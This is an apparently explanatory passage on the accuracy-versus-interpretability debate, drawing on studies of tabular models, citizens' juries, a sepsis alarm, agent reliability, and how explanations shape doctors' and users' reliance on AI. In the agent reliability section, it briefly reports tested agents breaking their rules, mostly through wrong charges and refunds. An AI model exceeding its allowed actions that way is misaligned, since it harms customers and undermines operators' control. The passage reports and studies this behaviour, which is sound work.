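Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule would allow System O if T were the best interpretable alternative. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. O's maker would then have to show that it had tried them, and the hospital could see how much accuracy it would gain by giving up reasons.

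### How large the gap is on tables of data

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that in a comparison on nearly 100 datasets, people could use a more explainable model "without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70% of them.

In the study's full results, the best opaque model scored higher than the best explainable one on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The popular version of the finding can be right only if it ignores small losses. Most of the gaps were small, but a few were very large. The researchers also limited explainable models to about seven rules, branches or coefficients, based on how much people can hold in short-term memory. This limit is strict, and a loan officer with time to read could probably follow a longer model.

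The size of the gap also depends on which interpretable method people use. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.701 and the best opaque model scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and the best opaque model 0.638, but a neural network designed to be interpretable reached 0.634. On a third, that network scored 0.878 and the best opaque model 0.942.

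Newer opaque models for tabular data are large networks that developers train in advance and apply to new datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tests inspectable versions of one such model. Across 55 datasets, the best inspectable version averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 82.91% for a closely matched opaque version and 83.33% for the strongest version of the original model. Even the larger difference is about five extra errors per 1,000 cases.

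However, people can inspect only part of how the model works. It bases each prediction on a weighted comparison with known cases, so Rosa's bank could tell her which past borrowers had counted most against her, but not why the network treated them as similar to her.

### Scans, proteins and language

System O reads scans, so most of this evidence does not apply to it. Grote and Buchholz accept that interpretable models can match opaque ones on structured data, but point out that machine learning tends to be most useful for other kinds of data, such as images.

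One type of neural network for images compares parts of a new picture with typical examples it has learned, and highlights the areas it used. Researchers have applied it to lumps in mammograms, with accuracy close to the best available. A doctor can see which example the network matched to a lump and disagree. But the network is still too complex for anyone to follow its calculations, so it is interpretable in a weaker sense than a list of three rules.

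Grote and Buchholz also discuss AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think accuracy should clearly take priority there, because scientists can treat each prediction as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. Simpler models might match AlphaFold once researchers understand which parts of it matter, but nobody had tried this when Grote and Buchholz wrote.

None of these comparisons includes a large language model. INSEAD Knowledge lists ChatGPT among the tools for which only an opaque approach may be feasible. A short list of rules cannot summarise a patient's medical history, so there is no simple model to compare with a language model on such tasks. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her examples were mostly predictions from tabular data, so the remark is weak evidence about systems that write or hold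 conversations.

### Whether people understand the interpretable model

Researchers usually call a model interpretable because of its type, without checking whether anyone understands it. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested how well people understood different types of model. They built two interpretable and two opaque models for each of two tasks: identifying Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington. Participants saw details of a pupil or house and tried to predict the model's output. They also tried to pick the factor that had mattered most to a result, and rated how well they understood the model.

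Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how explainable people considered interpretable and opaque models. The highest scores on both practical tests came from people using opaque models. Extra information sometimes confused participants. For example, when they saw a diagram of a decision tree, many assumed the factor at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

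This weakens the assumption that a model is understandable just because it is a simple type, but it does not show that opaque models are just as good for every purpose. Someone might correctly predict that the bank will refuse Rosa without knowing that it has counted a loan she no longer owes. Grote and Buchholz add that participants in such studies are rarely experts, have little at stake and are using the model for the first time. A loan officer who used the same decision tree every day might learn to read it properly.

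The two kinds of model had similar overall accuracy. The opaque ones did better only on a measure designed for limited resources, such as how many of the 25% of pupils ranked most at risk really were at risk. That difference could matter to a school that can afford to tutor only a quarter of its pupils.

### When a worse score gives a better result

Fazelpour argues that choosing an interpretable model need not sacrifice accuracy in the sense people care about, even if the model scores lower. A trade-off between two measures of a model is different from a conflict between the values behind them. Fazelpour gives three reasons.

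A measure may be a poor stand-in for the value it is meant to capture. A health system that wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs used a model that predicted spending instead. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. A model that was worse at predicting spending could have been fairer and better at identifying need. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites a case in which designers kept a decision tree simple to win people's trust, but people lost trust in its predictions when they learned that they came from a simple decision tree.

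Fazelpour's next reason is that a model is often only one part of a decision. The patient needs the doctor and the system together to get the diagnosis right, and the most accurate system may not be the one that helps the doctor most. The less accurate pneumonia model that Caruana's team preferred is an example.

Third, people adapt to a model over time. Suppose a system misreads 150 of every 1,000 scans, and 120 of those errors are on scans of children. Doctors know this weakness and carefully reread every child's scan, so only the other 30 errors get through. An update then reduces the total to 100 errors, but 80 of them are on adults' scans, which doctors have learned to accept. If the doctors keep their old habits, 80 errors now get through, so the hospital makes more mistakes even though the system is more accurate. Fazelpour therefore thinks it can be worth giving up some accuracy to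 keep an updated model consistent with what its users understand about it.

London's warning that less accurate models leave more diseases undetected holds only if a more accurate model leads to more accurate final diagnoses. But Fazelpour shows only that a model with a lower score can lead to better results, not that it usually does, and accepts that conflicts between values will remain. Because T scores seven points lower, the hospital still has a reason to prefer O unless someone shows that doctors make up the difference.

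### Five days of deliberation

If explanation does reduce accuracy, the people affected may have views about which should take priority. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI, then voted in secret.

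In every case they chose among three systems. System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Use | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
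| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the medical cases, jurors said accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to them because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They also wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought an explanation could help an offender change.

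The choice of witnesses may have contributed to this large contrast. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The recruitment result also varied between cities. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B.

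### Seven surveys and a slider

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked many more people but gave them much less time to think. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

Three studies asked people how important it was, for about 20 uses, that an AI system be explainable even if it was accurate. In the two with nationally representative samples, the average rating was about 3.7 out of 5. In the third, the median rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. A fourth study varied the details of five uses: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight. People wanted explanations more when the stakes were higher or resources were scarcer. A fifth study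 found that people still wanted explanations for systems described as 90% accurate.

In the last two studies, people set a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when stakes were high or resources were scarce.

The preference for accuracy was modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably preferred explanation. In the larger study, of 1,344 people, higher stakes had a tiny effect, 0.06 of a standard deviation. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

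### Why the answers differ

The jurors were responding to whether a decision had a correct answer, whether the data were likely to be biased, and whether the person affected could use the reasons. High stakes cannot explain their votes, since the stakes are high in criminal justice too. Nussberger and colleagues varied the stakes within each use and then combined the results for all five, which hides differences between uses. Their slider studies also left out criminal justice, where the jurors most wanted explanations.

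The amount of accuracy jurors had to give up for an explanation also differed. They could have a partial explanation and still get the accuracy of a human expert. At the far end of the slider, a full explanation came with an AI that was not accurate at all, so the explanation would be of little use.

Hunsicker, König and Langer used more realistic numbers in a 2025 experiment, published as *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent. Each person considered only one use for the system.

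As in the juries, people favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice, but the difference was much smaller. Among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, an estimated 41% would pick the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring. Together, the factors the experiment varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. The juries' result therefore seems more reliable in its direction than in its size.

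### What a preference can show

A patient who prefers System C assumes that it really is more accurate. The preference shows what the patient wants from a system that works as described, but it isn't evidence that the system does work that way, or that the patient had to choose between accuracy and explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues told jurors that explanations would reduce accuracy, while acknowledging that simple models are sometimes just as accurate. If a simple model were just as accurate for a particular recruitment system, the jurors could have had a full explanation without losing accuracy.

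People's preferences carry more weight when they are choosing for themselves. A patient can decide to do without an explanation of her own diagnosis, and a hospital that refused to let her might be overriding the autonomy that explanations are supposed to protect. The nine jurors who chose C for recruitment could not give up other people's claim to an explanation in the same way.

The jurors' votes are better evidence of what general rule the public would accept. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not require explanations of AI decisions in all circumstances. Article 86 of the EU AI Act already draws a line similar to the jurors', since it covers systems that sort CVs but probably not a diagnostic system like O.

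Neither the juries nor Nussberger's studies offered people a responsible party as an alternative to an explanation. Hunsicker and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their choice of system, but this had no reliable effect, and justifying a choice is different from answering for the system's errors. Jurors raised the question of responsibility themselves, though only in the medical cases. One group asked of System C, "who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong with fatal consequences?"

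Some of the demand for explanations may be a demand for accountability. A future study could test this by offering patients System T, System O as it is, and System O from a company that promises to investigate and pay for every error. If many of the patients who would otherwise choose T chose the third option, that would suggest they wanted T's reasons largely so that someone would answer for mistakes.

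## Whether measured accuracy carries over to decisions in use

The jurors who chose System C for diagnosing strokes assumed that its extra accuracy would benefit the patient. System O's 95% was measured on scans its maker had already collected, but the hospital wants better decisions about future patients. The figure can mislead if the cases change, if acting on a prediction changes what happens, or if an average hides erratic behaviour. Even if the figure stays accurate in use, it measures only the system's outputs, and doctors decide what to do with them.

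### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, also sold them a model that warned of sepsis. It built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported a 0.76 to 0.83 probability that the model would score a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It scored 0.63 on the same measure, where random scores would get 0.5. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, so about one alert in eight was right. Because only about 7% of stays involved sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

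Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well on old records without giving the doctor any new information.

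Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured this effect in 2024 using records from before the overhaul. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. So the patients were different, and warnings were also needed earlier than the point at which the model did well. Training on local records helps with the difference in patients but not necessarily with the timing.

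A hospital can also drift away from its own test without buying anything, as its patients change or a supplier alters a model unannounced.

### When acting on a prediction changes the result

Liu, Raji and Zhou (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers build many automated decision systems to solve a prediction problem, but that the systems act as policy interventions once they are in use. They want developers to study the resulting decisions and outcomes as well as the predictions.

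Suppose a school uses a model to find pupils who are likely to drop out. In a test on 1,000 past pupils, the model flags 100, of whom 70 dropped out, and misses 30 others who dropped out. It is right about 940 pupils, or 94%. The school then uses the model on a similar new year group and tutors every pupil it flags. Of the 70 flagged pupils who would have dropped out, 40 stay on. The model is now right about only 900 pupils, so its accuracy has fallen to 90% because the tutoring worked.

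Retraining the model on the new records could make things worse. In those records, only 30% of pupils like these drop out, but without tutoring 70% would. A school that trusted the retrained model might decide that these pupils no longer needed much help.

Accurate predictions may also lead the school to tutor the wrong pupils. Suppose it has 50 tutoring places. One group of 50 pupils has an 80% risk of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 76%. Another group of 50 has a 40% risk, which tutoring would lower to 20%. If the school uses a model that ranks pupils perfectly by risk, it will tutor the first group and keep about two more pupils in school, when tutoring the second group would have kept about ten more. The school needs to know how much tutoring helps each group, which it can't learn by testing the predictions. It could find out by tutoring a random half of each group for a year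 and comparing the results.

This problem is smaller for System O, because reading a scan does not change whether the patient has a tumour today. But the problem returns once the hospital uses O to decide whom to treat first.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

AI agents raise a different difficulty, because an agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to measure what an average success rate leaves out. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a particular task, then

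outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Two agents that each attempt five tasks five times could both succeed in 60% of runs but differ in consistency. If the first always completes three of the tasks and always fails the other two, its consistency score is 1. If the second completes every task in three runs out of five, its score is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the three tasks it can do and keep the other two for its staff. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, which fails each task in two runs out of five.

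An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure has to be read alongside the success rate. Agents also have less room to be inconsistent as they improve. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are spread across tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) Each model attempted each task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the data format, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

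| Dimension | What the measures cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts | Low success consistency in all models; similar kinds of step, but in varying order |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and formats; rewording still upset many |
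| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and is higher when it succeeds | The match improved in newer models; the second ability improved on airline tasks but not on general ones |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks its rules, and how much harm this does | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

An agent can have one part of predictability without the other. If it reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

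The overall reliability score is the average of the first three rows. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They instead treat safety as a constraint, as a hospital might set a minimum for records.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, while success rates rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results come from two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each, and another AI model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover models released since. They show that a buyer cannot infer consistency from a rising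 success rate, and that measuring consistency takes little more than running the same test several times.

Rabanser and colleagues think an agent's required reliability should depend on how independently it works. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but not if its output takes effect at once. This assumes that the reviewer catches the failures.

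### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Buijsman doubts that reviewers can be relied on for this, and uses that doubt to argue against people who care only about accuracy. He reads London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma as relying on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which counts a procedure as just if it leads to the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example. But the result that matters is the final decision, and in high-stakes settings a person usually makes that decision after seeing the system's output. If people ignore good advice or accept bad advice, a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions, so someone who cares only about outcomes should want more than accuracy.

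Buijsman says outcomes also depend on how well an organisation corrects its mistakes later, which is harder when it has only an output and a score. But most of his evidence comes from experiments on the moment of decision.

### Advice on fake hotel reviews

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each of 16 reviews alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They earned 12 cents for each correct answer. In the group that saw the AI's advice without explanations, 55.5% of first answers and 53.9% of final answers were correct.

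Buijsman presents this as a case in which advice that was 86% accurate did not help. The system was right on about 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time, to see how people handled wrong advice. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 50%, so the experiment doesn't show that people failed to use accurate advice.

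Its other results are more useful. When participants had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept it 72% of the time. When they had the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched only 30% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, if nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with,

final accuracy = share where both are right + 0.72 × share where only the person is right + 0.30 × share where only the AI is right

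If the advice is right half the time and the errors are independent of each other, the formula gives about 54%, close to the observed result. If the advice had been right 86% of the time and people had treated it the same way, the formula would give about 65%. That is roughly nine points more than they scored working alone, but about 21 points less than they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. This calculation supports a weaker version of Buijsman's claim, that much of a system's accuracy can fail to carry over to the decisions people make with it.

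### Being told how accurate a model is

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether people follow a model more closely when they are told it is more accurate. They asked 1,994 people to make 40 predictions each about whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All of them saw the same predictions from the model, and halfway through they all learned that it had been right 80% of the time so far.

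A model's stated accuracy slightly affected how often people agreed with it. Buijsman reports that people agreed 81% of the time when told the model was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Seeing the model's real performance weakened the effect. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy hardly mattered after people saw that the model was right only 55% of the time. A bonus for correct answers made no significant difference.

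People were therefore sensibly learning from experience. But a doctor who uses System O may not find out for months whether a clear scan was really clear, and so may be slower to correct a misleading figure than someone who gets feedback after 20 speed dates. Yin and colleagues also measured only trust, not whether the final predictions improved.

### Recruiters with a better system

Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* seems to help Buijsman's case most. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with a system they knew to be 75%, 85% or 100% accurate.

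Dell'Acqua expected that a better system would make people lazier. In a simplified version of his model, a recruiter can always get the right answer by checking an application carefully, but finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points. If the system is right 75% of the time, checking adds 25 points, so the recruiter checks and every decision is right. If the system is right 85% of the time, checking would add only 15 points, so the recruiter follows its advice and 15% of decisions are wrong.

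The recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and their decisions were slightly worse. The difference in decision quality was statistically significant only when the measure included how confident recruiters were, not when it counted only correct decisions. Both groups did better on average than recruiters working alone, and those with the perfect system did best. More experienced recruiters gained most from the 75% system and did worse with the more accurate systems than less experienced recruiters did.

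Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate system and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate system. "Falling asleep" is therefore an odd description, because recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right 85% of the time. To score only 74.4%, they must have overruled correct advice in at least a tenth of cases. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better system more warmly, so its accuracy may not be what changed recruiters' behaviour, and he doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate.

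Another experiment that Buijsman describes gives better evidence of harm from following advice too readily. Consultants who used GPT-4, a 2023 model, did 23% worse on a business problem than consultants without it, because the model lacked some of the context. Those who used it to invent new products, a task that suited it, did 40% better. A system's record on one kind of task can evidently encourage people to use it badly on another.

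### Testing the decision instead of the system

A defender of reliability can accept all these results and reply that they show a hospital should test the whole procedure, meaning O together with the doctors who use it, the time they have and the order in which they see information. London's proposed trials and Durán's reliability indicators already go beyond a test score. On this view, measuring the wrong process was a mistake, but it gives no reason to reject reliability as the standard.

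The reply also changes which system looks better. Suppose doctors alone are right about 80% of scans and their errors are independent of the system's. With O, they switch from a wrong answer to its correct one 90% of the time, but they keep a correct answer when O is wrong only 30% of the time, because O lists no findings they could dispute. Their final accuracy is about 94.3%, slightly below O's accuracy by itself. If T's listed findings raise those rates to 95% and 80%, the doctors reach about 94.8%, even though T is the less accurate system. These rates are invented and generous to T, and a hospital would need to measure the real ones.

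Measuring errors in how people rely on AI can also show what to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates following a system too often or too seldom from following it in the wrong cases. In its reanalysis of Lai and Tan's (2018) experiment on fake reviews, people who knew the model's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw highlighted words. Sometimes it may be better not to show people the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of several such experiments, favours collecting the person's judgement and the AI's independently and then combining them.

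Collins draws a harsher conclusion from the recruiters' results. If human involvement lowers a system's accuracy from 85% to 74%, an employer who cares about outcomes should remove people from simple prediction tasks. This is a serious problem for Buijsman, because his argument starts from outcomes and could end up favouring automation. The objection is strongest where the test closely resembles the job, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment. But a hospital that removed its doctors would lose the people most likely to notice that a new scanner had made O unreliable, and average accuracy over ordinary cases would not show that loss.

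### A trial in which screening improved

The Swedish MASAI trial gives some reason to be more hopeful. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and any areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

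Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those working without it. They did 44% less reading and recalled about the same share of healthy women. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear result, which are more likely to be ones that screening should have caught. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that reducing the reading did not increase the number of dangerous cancers missed.

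This arrangement showed the radiologist the AI's opinion, whereas in the Swedish one that Buijsman recommends, the AI and the radiologist work separately. Buijsman would have expected this to cause trouble, but the decisions improved. The radiologists were specialists doing their normal work, and the marks showed them where to look, though not why, so they were better placed than people guessing about hotel reviews.

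The trial tested one AI system, with one set of rules for who reads which mammograms, in one country's screening programme. A hospital that bought the same software but had nobody read the low-scoring mammograms would be using a different procedure, and would need a new trial to know whether it was safe.

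## Whether explanations, records and accountability improve decisions or only raise trust

The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw both a score and marks on suspicious areas. No group saw the score without the marks, so the trial does not show whether the marks helped radiologists notice tumours or only made them more willing to agree with the AI.

A hospital can tell these effects apart by counting how often doctors follow a system when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers about 1,000 scans and is right on 900. Doctors follow 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so they get 810 + 40 = 850 scans right. The hospital then tries two new displays. The first is reassuring and raises both rates by five percentage points. The second is revealing and lowers the rate for wrong answers to 40%, while doctors still follow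 90% of the right ones.

| Display | Correct decisions if the system is right on 900 scans | Correct decisions if a new scanner makes it right on only 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 | 600 |
| Reassuring | 890 | 590 |
| Revealing | 870 | 720 |

The reassuring display leads to more accurate decisions while the system works well, because doctors had been overruling too many right answers. But the hospital could have got the same benefit by telling doctors to agree with the system more often, and the display makes their decisions worse once the system fails. An increase in trust, or even in accuracy under normal conditions, therefore does not by itself show that a measure helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

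### Links to sources

A link to a source is about the simplest record of where an answer came from. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some participants saw links with the answers and others did not. They rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the bias rating.

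Links raised this average by 0.091 points. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the bad link probably lowered trust by no more than about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links had added.

These effects are small. The two versions of the answer had the same text and differed in only one link. A bad link does not make an answer false, so a reader who noticed it could reasonably have kept believing the answer.

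The inflation result is more worrying, because links raised trust in Google's answer too, even though it was wrong. The answer recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake.

Few people seem to have opened the links. Participants who were given links made only about one extra click for every three answers and spent about six seconds longer on each page. They also had little reason to check, since Li and Aral paid everyone a fixed $2.40. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine might check more carefully.

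Other features changed trust more than links did. Some people saw the percentage of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. The percentages were random, but high ones produced 0.213 points more trust than low ones. Another group saw orange highlighting on statements that other web pages contradicted and, in some answers, green highlighting on statements with good sources. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points overall. The drop could be a sensible reaction to the orange warnings, but people rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the right sentences.

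Links can still protect readers who never open them. If each of 1,000 readers has a 1% chance of opening a bad link and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99.9%. The other readers benefit if the company then corrects the answer. A log of one patient's scan has far fewer readers, so a hospital that wanted the same protection would have to assign someone to check it.

### Charts that show what counted

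Many explanations of AI outputs are charts showing how much each piece of information counted for or against a result. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether such charts help people notice errors. They asked 218 people to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each person read the applicants' CVs and saw an algorithm's rating of each applicant's suitability. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low.

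Half of the participants also saw a bar chart for each applicant. The charts for the wrong ratings contained clues that the ratings were wrong. For example, one showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. People with charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people without them. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to spot such conflicts and move further away. The charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate.

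People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the others, but they did not say they trusted it more. A hospital that surveyed its doctors only about trust could therefore miss the harm a chart was doing.

The result about wrong ratings comes from an analysis the researchers added after their main prediction failed, so it needs replication. The "accurate" ratings also came from only six graduate students, who had judged the applicants in a pilot study. Still, Hunsicker and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

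One reason may be that checking a chart takes about as much work as making the decision. To judge whether the grade should have counted against the applicant, a person has to read the CV and decide what a good grade is worth, and by then they hardly need the chart. People who skip this work may take the chart's neat bars as a sign that the algorithm was careful.

The chart may also misrepresent the algorithm. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in 2021 that many explanations come from a second model that only imitates the original. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors may feel they understand a system better when they have learned little about how it works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation, even if an expert sees no reason for the difference.

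This also weakens the link between explanation and accountability. If System O missed a tumour, an investigator who relied on an imitation of O might blame something that played no part in the error. Babic and colleagues would rather let doctors change a system's inputs and see how its output changes, which tests the system itself. They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment, such as dialysis, where fairness may require a model that people can read directly, even if it is less accurate.

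Buijsman thinks outcomes usually give us a reason to want explanations, but he accepts that current explanations typically do not lead people to rely on AI systems appropriately. His argument therefore depends largely on better explanations than most systems offer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Some explanations do help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier.

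In an experiment with mazes, a simulated AI chose one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its choice, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and chose the correct exit more often. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but didn't help, because following them took too much effort. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

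In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose checking always reveals whether the AI is right and lets the person find the correct exit. The AI is wrong 20% of the time, so checking is worth an average of 0.20 × 50 = 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus, but only 0.2 cents with the smaller one. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, like System O, checking would be worth 2.5 cents even with the larger bonus. The more accurate a system is, the easier checking must be for people to bother. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly warns managers that keeping human checkers alert costs more as errors become rarer.

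*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) offers further evidence from tasks whose answers people can check. In its two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They saw an AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations were meant to make people think for themselves. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely with a full one. This fits the view that an explanation helps by saving effort.

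Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that let its doctors choose a display by vote might get one that works poorly.

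Mazes and spelling are much easier to check than most important decisions. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. System T's list of findings can't prove that a patient has cancer, although a doctor may be able to check a finding by measuring a shadow. An error in a bar chart about a job applicant would be harder to see than a route that crosses a wall.

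The benefit of a good display may also fade as people get used to the system, which a hospital would miss if it tested the display for only one afternoon. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on such formats and reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later made mistakes, people were worse at noticing even obvious ones.

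### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

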